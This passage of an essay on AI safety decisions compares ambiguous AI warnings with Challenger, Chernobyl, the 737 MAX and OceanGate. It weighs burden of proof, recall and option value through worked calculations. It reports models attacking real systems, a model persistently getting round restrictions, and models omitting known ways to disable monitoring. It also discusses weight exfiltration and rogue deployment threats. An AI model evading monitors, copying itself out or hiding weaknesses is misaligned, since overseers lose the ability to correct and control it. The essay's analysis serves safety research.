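Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views. Those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from moving quickly than the companies' employees do. Publication would make it harder for one interested party to decide how the evidence is interpreted, even though some of it would remain unclear.

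### Clear warnings and missing remedies

The Chernobyl and 737 MAX cases suggest that ambiguity is not the main reason organisations override objections, because clear evidence did not prevent it. The reactor's designers and the aircraft's regulator could accept what their evidence meant and still decide that the danger was tolerable for a while.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the main problem is that warning signs are of little use to people who don't know what to do about them, rather than that the signs are ambiguous. They argue this in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is OceanGate, a company that took paying customers down to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible, *Titan*.

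OceanGate fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told critics that these would warn of a failure. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told managers that repeated dives could damage the hull and that the sensors might give only milliseconds of warning before it collapsed. He refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in strain. The company made several more dives without trouble. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded and killed all five people aboard.

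Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that OceanGate lacked a theory of which readings were dangerous, and that AI developers are in the same position. Nobody can say how a model's aims will change as it becomes more capable, so developers can't tell from a worrying test result what to fix. They usually retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. By contrast, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Will there be warning shots?*, NASA could trace the probable causes of the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew to particular wires, materials and design choices, then rebuild the spacecraft.

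The *Titan* case supports part of this argument. Without a theory to interpret it, a physical measurement was an ambiguous warning, so measurement alone does not make evidence clear. But OceanGate could have stopped diving and scanned the hull, as Lochridge had asked. That remedy was unwelcome because it would have taken time and money. People who say nothing can be done about a warning may mean that nothing can be done without giving up the schedule. An AI company that doesn't know how to repair a model can also stop.

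The lack of a remedy and an ambiguous warning sign can also reinforce each other, as they did during *Columbia*'s flight. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of the claim that ambiguity makes objections easier to override. Some alarming AI behaviour may be role-play and some may be strategic, and they write that engineers who cannot tell the difference are much more likely to charge ahead. The engineers might be right most of the time, but that would not be good enough if a single mistake could be fatal.

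They also doubt that a plainer warning would help much, because people could interpret even a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI in ways that suit them. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might argue that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they needed to build better systems faster to defend against it. The harm would be undeniable, but people would still disagree about what to do next.

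### When doubt makes people cautious

Uncertainty does not always encourage people to go ahead. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. When people can win money by drawing a ball of a given colour, most prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour it is.

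This preference, called ambiguity aversion, does not fit any single set of probabilities. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the second. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they seem to think the same of black. But the two chances must add up to 100%. One possible explanation is that people judge each bet by the worst probability they consider reasonable.

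If the chance of disaster at launch is between 5% and 20%, that rule treats it as 20%, so a decision-maker with a limit of 10% would not launch. An ambiguity-averse decision-maker therefore behaves like someone who requires proof of safety, and would side with the objectors in the middle row of the table.

But this aversion appears mainly when people can compare an unknown risk with a known one. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked people what they would pay for a chance to win $100 from urns like Ellsberg's. People who considered both urns offered about $24 for the known one and $15 for the unknown one. When separate groups considered one urn each, they offered about $18 for either. A company deciding whether to release a model may have no known risk to compare it with, especially if waiting also carries unknown risks, such as a less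 careful rival getting ahead. The company's managers also gain from a release whose risks fall largely on other people, whereas Ellsberg's bettors were choosing for themselves.

The events of summer 2026 are better evidence of caution under uncertainty. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It called for the means to slow down together and did not ask any one company to stop. Some senior leaders also signed, so it was not simply a protest by staff against management.

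In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for what it does. The pause applied to the company's frontier models, including the one later released as Astra. The larger training run remained on hold while the company improved security and looked for more evidence that the model was aligned.

Anthropic acted without waiting to find out whether its models had known they were attacking real systems. It stopped outside testers' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August, it had restarted the tests and most of the training, but some training environments stayed closed until staff could check them by hand.

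These pauses show that developers can act on an ambiguous warning, but the ambiguity was only about what had gone on inside the models. Nobody disputed that the models had entered other organisations' computers. A company has selfish reasons to stop a system that might do so again, because the company could face lawsuits and lose customers. The pauses were also partial and mostly short. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if the only warning were a disputed test result and acting on it meant cancelling a release.

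### Who has to prove what

Both companies' smaller decisions about unclear warnings show the effect of the burden of proof more directly. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag training environments in which a model might learn to cheat. In its August account, Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. Reviewers were already struggling to keep up with the flags. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

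OpenAI adopted a rule for its most serious alerts under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. An alert that is as likely to be false as real therefore stops the work, whereas the work would continue if staff had to confirm a violation before pausing. Some of the pauses will be unnecessary, and people may come to resent the rule if false alarms are common.

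Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes a similar rule for development as a whole. Companies would start measuring early signs that AI is accelerating its own progress, and would pause if they saw them unless specified protections were already in place. Objectors would have to show only that the signs had appeared, not that the acceleration was dangerous. The dispute over 1.97 shows that even that could be hard to establish, so the rule would also have to state what happens when a measurement is too close to the threshold to settle the question.

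Organisations overrode clear warnings about the reactor and the 737 MAX, so overrides can happen without ambiguity. Ambiguity doesn't always lead to an override either, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused with important questions unanswered. It helps people who want to proceed when objectors have to prove the danger, and it probably helps them more when they gain from going ahead and others bear the risk. How much it helps is unknown, because most of the real cases are famous for ending badly, and nobody has counted the objections that succeeded or the overrides that did no harm.

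A written rule that safety must be proven may not stop managers from overriding people who object. NASA had such a rule, but before both shuttle disasters the people who were worried ended up having to prove danger instead. Ambiguous evidence made this switch harder to notice, because managers could ask for more proof of danger and believe they were only being rigorous.

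## Does ambiguity make irreversible mistakes more likely?

Ambiguity makes irreversible mistakes more likely when harm can become permanent before people agree on what the warning signs mean. It can also let one model's flaw pass unnoticed into later models. But poor evidence is a weak reason to wait if waiting won't improve it.

### Lost lives and lost chances

Nobody could undo the deaths in the three engineering disasters, and much of the land around Chernobyl is still empty. But people could still stop and repair the machines.

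The shuttle stayed on the ground for 32 months, until *Discovery* flew on 29 September 1988. NASA had redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring, heaters, and a metal lip to limit how far the gap could open, and replacing the putty with overlapping insulation. The next 87 flights landed safely.

The Soviet Union kept its other RBMK reactors and modified all of them over several years. It restarted Chernobyl's three surviving units between October 1986 and December 1987. Operators had to keep a reserve of 43 to 48 rods instead of 26 to 30. Engineers put fixed absorbers back into the cores and raised the fuel's enrichment, which made the void coefficient much less positive. They also redesigned the control rods to remove the water beneath the graphite, cut full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a faster emergency system.

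The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

These corrections were possible because people knew where every shuttle, reactor and airliner was, and the machines stayed out of service once people stopped them. People repaired the machines more reliably than the organisations. NASA, for example, later lost *Columbia*. An AI system that did little harm at first could still be a worse mistake than any of these failures if nobody could stop or repair it later.

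### Which AI systems can a developer withdraw?

A model that runs only on its developer's computers is the easiest to withdraw. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days by returning them to an earlier version.

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests could not recall the copies. Publishing weights on purpose lets outside researchers examine the model, which may improve the evidence about it, but the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

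When people depend on a model, withdrawing it can be difficult even if it is technically easy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A hospital that had reorganised its work around a model would have much better grounds for objecting. If the warning about the model were ambiguous, the hospital could also reasonably argue that withdrawing it was more dangerous than keeping it.

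A model's work also remains after the model is switched off. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Switching Claude off would not remove a flaw it had already written into that code.

An AI system would be hardest to withdraw if it were running somewhere its developer did not know about or could not reach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of this danger, which METR calls rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

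### Threats that need to succeed only once

In its August report, Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company. In Mowshowitz's summary, the argument about reversible threats is that a model would have to think about causing harm so much before it succeeded that Anthropic would catch it at least once.

The argument that monitors will eventually notice repeated attempts is much stronger when early successes can be undone. If monitors have an independent 20% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that they notice at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Staff can then repair the damage from earlier attempts. But if the first attempt succeeds and nobody can undo it, noticing a later one won't repair the damage.

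Anthropic concentrates on two irreversible threats. A model might copy its weights to outside computers and run there, or it might keep running on Anthropic's computers without permission. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect either and limit the harm. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He also sees no reason to assume that the harm would be limited if Model 2, Anthropic's unreleased internal model, got out.

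Anthropic does much of its monitoring by examining records after the event, although closed-off environments and automatic blocks can prevent some actions. The report describes some simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither mentioned these methods. The models may not have known about them, but a model that planned to use them would also have had a reason to leave them out.

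Even a reversible mistake continues until somebody finds it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The setting that turned off the filters also kept the traffic from reaching any review system. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them with a Claude model, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clearly concerning misuse. But if somebody had learned how to make a weapon, turning the filters back on would not have removed that knowledge.

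### When a model helps to align its successors

A flaw can outlast the model that has it if that model helps to train or check the next one. Anthropic already uses Claude in this way. Mowshowitz describes how a Claude Mythos model screens training environments for any that might reward power-seeking, while Opus models monitor internal use and review code. A flawed checker might miss the same flaw in its successor, which would then check the model after that.

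Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that handing alignment research to AI is very important and has a real chance of working, but could fail in many ways. The essay mainly distinguishes types of research by how easily people can evaluate the results. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and hopes that doing a lot of it would help them automate the rest safely.

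A method for finding hidden flaws is relatively easy to check, because researchers can plant flaws and count how many it finds. It is much harder to check an argument that a model will still behave well once it has enough power to resist correction, because nobody can safely give the model that power as a test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if they had no hidden objective. People might then unintentionally release a misaligned system. The plan discussed in the paper starts by building agents for experimental work, such as writing code and designing tests, and confirming that they are not scheming. That would not be enough, because alignment research also includes vaguer tasks that people find hard to supervise.

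Errors could also accumulate. If each new model has a 3% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that its predecessor cannot detect, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Later checks could remove some of these flaws, but only if the checkers did not have the same flaws. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes might make people complacent and leave little margin for error if the method suddenly failed.

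A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that work on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, because revenue gives researchers a fairly objective measure of progress and they can recover from a failure and try again. Judgements about alignment depend on people who may be wrong, and a bad enough failure could prevent another attempt.

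The August risk report includes a small example of a model contributing to the evidence about itself. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything, or omitted or redacted too much. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The model first declared its conflict of interest, then called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful. But it criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

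The criticisms were useful, and Anthropic deserves some credit for printing them. But less than a month later, the company concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way when it attacked real systems. We can't tell from the review whether a similar bias affected what the model noticed, because a reviewer with a blind spot can still find faults elsewhere. Anthropic's staff could check this review against the same records. If later models write assessments that people cannot check, an error about one model could shape the training of the next before anyone could correct it.

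### What is waiting worth?

In 1974 economists showed why people should be more reluctant to make a choice they cannot undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value was uncertain. Owners who wait may learn more and can still build later, but once they build, they cannot restore the land. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more is called option value.

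An invented example shows how this applies to releasing a model. The model has a 5% chance of being misaligned. Releasing it gains 100 if it is aligned and loses 1,000 if it is misaligned, so the expected gain is 0.95 × 100 = 95 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Waiting for a test subtracts 10 from the payoff. The test never raises a false alarm, and the company cancels the release if the model fails.

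| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 95 − 50 | 45 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 95 − 10 | 85 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of misaligned models | 95 − 25 − 10 | 60 |
| Wait for a useless test | 95 − 50 − 10 | 35 |
| Deploy now, with a recall that limits the loss to 100 | 95 − 5 | 90 |

If the test catches a share *q* of misaligned models, waiting is worth 35 + 50*q*, which is more than 45 only if *q* is above 20%. A weaker test would not be worth the delay, even though the possible loss is ten times the possible gain.

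False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the test that catches half of misaligned models also fails 20% of aligned ones, the company loses a fifth of the expected gain, or 19. The value of waiting falls from 60 to 41, slightly less than the value of deploying now. Failing this test has a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, which makes it stronger evidence of misalignment than the alarming result in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 2.

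People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether to wait. For someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 1%, deploying now is worth 99 − 10 = 89, the same as waiting for a perfect test, so waiting for an imperfect one is worse than deploying now. For someone who puts the chance at 10%, deploying now is worth 90 − 100 = −10, so they would cancel the release if no useful test were available.

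Delaying a release is therefore less valuable when the evidence is poor, unless the delay improves the evidence. A manager may be right that another month of the same tests would settle nothing, but that doesn't justify releasing the model. If the danger is high enough and no test can reduce it, the better choice is not to release the model at all.

A delay can also help without improving the evidence. Waiting for warmer weather would have made *Challenger*'s joints safer even if nobody had learned anything about them. An AI developer could use a delay to make recall possible. In the example, spending the 10 on a recall system that limits the loss to 100 makes the release worth 95 − 5 − 10 = 80. That is better than waiting for the test that catches half of misaligned models, even though the developer still wouldn't know whether the model was aligned.

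### A recall has to come in time

In the table, the recall always works. If it sometimes fails, and each failure leads to the full loss of 1,000, deploying now is worth less. If the alternative is to wait for a perfect test that costs 10, deploying now is better only if the recall works more than about 89% of the time. If the alternative is to wait for the test that catches half of misaligned models, the recall has to work more than two thirds of the time, assuming the company could also use the recall after waiting.

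Ambiguous warnings make recalls less reliable because people take longer to order them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its newly released model is seriously misaligned, and will withdraw it once that chance passes 50%. The model is in fact misaligned, and one independent warning arrives each week. If each warning has a likelihood ratio of 10, the company withdraws the model after two weeks, in time to prevent harm that would become permanent in the fourth. If the warnings are more ambiguous, with a ratio of 2, it withdraws the model after five weeks, which is too late to prevent that harm.

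A lower threshold can offset some of this delay. If the company withdraws the model when the chance passes 20%, three of the weaker warnings are enough. But it will then withdraw more models without serious faults, and customers who depend on those models may press it to raise the threshold again.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX four and a half months after the first crash. People died because of the delay, but the FAA could still ground the aircraft. If a model used a delay of the same length to spread copies of itself, people might no longer be able to shut it down.

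### One chance or many small failures

Yudkowsky and Soares think no recall will work for the AI system that matters most. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that humanity has essentially already lost once it faces a rogue superintelligence. They do not expect damage to grow in proportion to an AI's ability, so a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Systems too weak to be dangerous may never do anything unambiguously alarming. By the time an escape attempt succeeds, people may have grown used to hearing about failed ones.

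They also think that engineers learn from a disaster only when they were already close to a working design. In their view, NASA was that close at the time of the Apollo 1 fire, but AI developers are not. NASA's rebuilt spacecraft worked on 15 of the next 16 missions.

If they are right, the invented loss of 1,000 is far too small. With a loss of 10,000 and no working recall, deploying now is worth −405. Even waiting for the test that catches half of misaligned models is worth −165 if the company releases every model that passes. Waiting for a test that catches 90% is worth 35, but nobody has shown that any alignment test catches that many when the models may recognise the test.

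The case for gradual release is that many small failures can replace a single large one. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would deploy less powerful systems first to avoid having "one shot to get it right". Some flaws appear only in use, so a small, reversible release may teach a developer more than another month of tests. The simple calculation leaves this out because it assumes that a company can learn by waiting.

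OpenAI's experience with its long-running internal model supports this argument. Limited use revealed that the model persistently got round restrictions, early enough for staff to suspend access and retrain it.

Learning from small failures depends on later failures resembling earlier ones. Mowshowitz expects some dangerous behaviour to appear suddenly. A model that can assess the risks of a strategy may not try it until it is likely to work, possibly long after the model first could. People often behave this way when being caught would have serious consequences. A series of small, corrected failures could therefore come before either a safe system or a sudden disaster, and would do little to show which was coming.

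Gradual release also depends on people acting on the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the COVID pandemic. Researchers still dispute whether it began with a laboratory leak, and governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to justify a ban. Whether or not they are right, the example shows that a disaster with an ambiguous cause may not lead to a correction.

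The argument for gradual release seems strongest for current models that run on their developers' own computers. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that such models cannot yet cause catastrophic harm, developers should usually get another chance after a mistake. The argument is weaker for published weights and for models that help align their successors. Each new release could also be the first that a developer cannot recall, and there is no agreed way to recognise that release beforehand. Cotra thinks it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even over a period of months.

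### When delay does lasting harm

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a model would speed up the discovery of a cancer treatment, some people will die because the treatment came later. A company that waits alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. If the rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, the delay prevents little harm unless the company uses the time to develop safeguards that the rival will adopt.

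The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made arguments both for and against long delays to reduce risk. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible future people, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) instead considers the interests of people already alive, who will otherwise die of ageing and disease. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Under many of its assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

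Even if we count only people now alive, a rough calculation suggests that delaying superintelligence by a year would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of a misaligned one killing everybody by more than about 0.75 percentage points. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, and the calculation assumes that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. A year spent repeating tests that a model can recognise might not reduce the risk by that much, but a year spent finding a way to check the model's aims, or making sure that people could still shut it down, might reduce it by much more.
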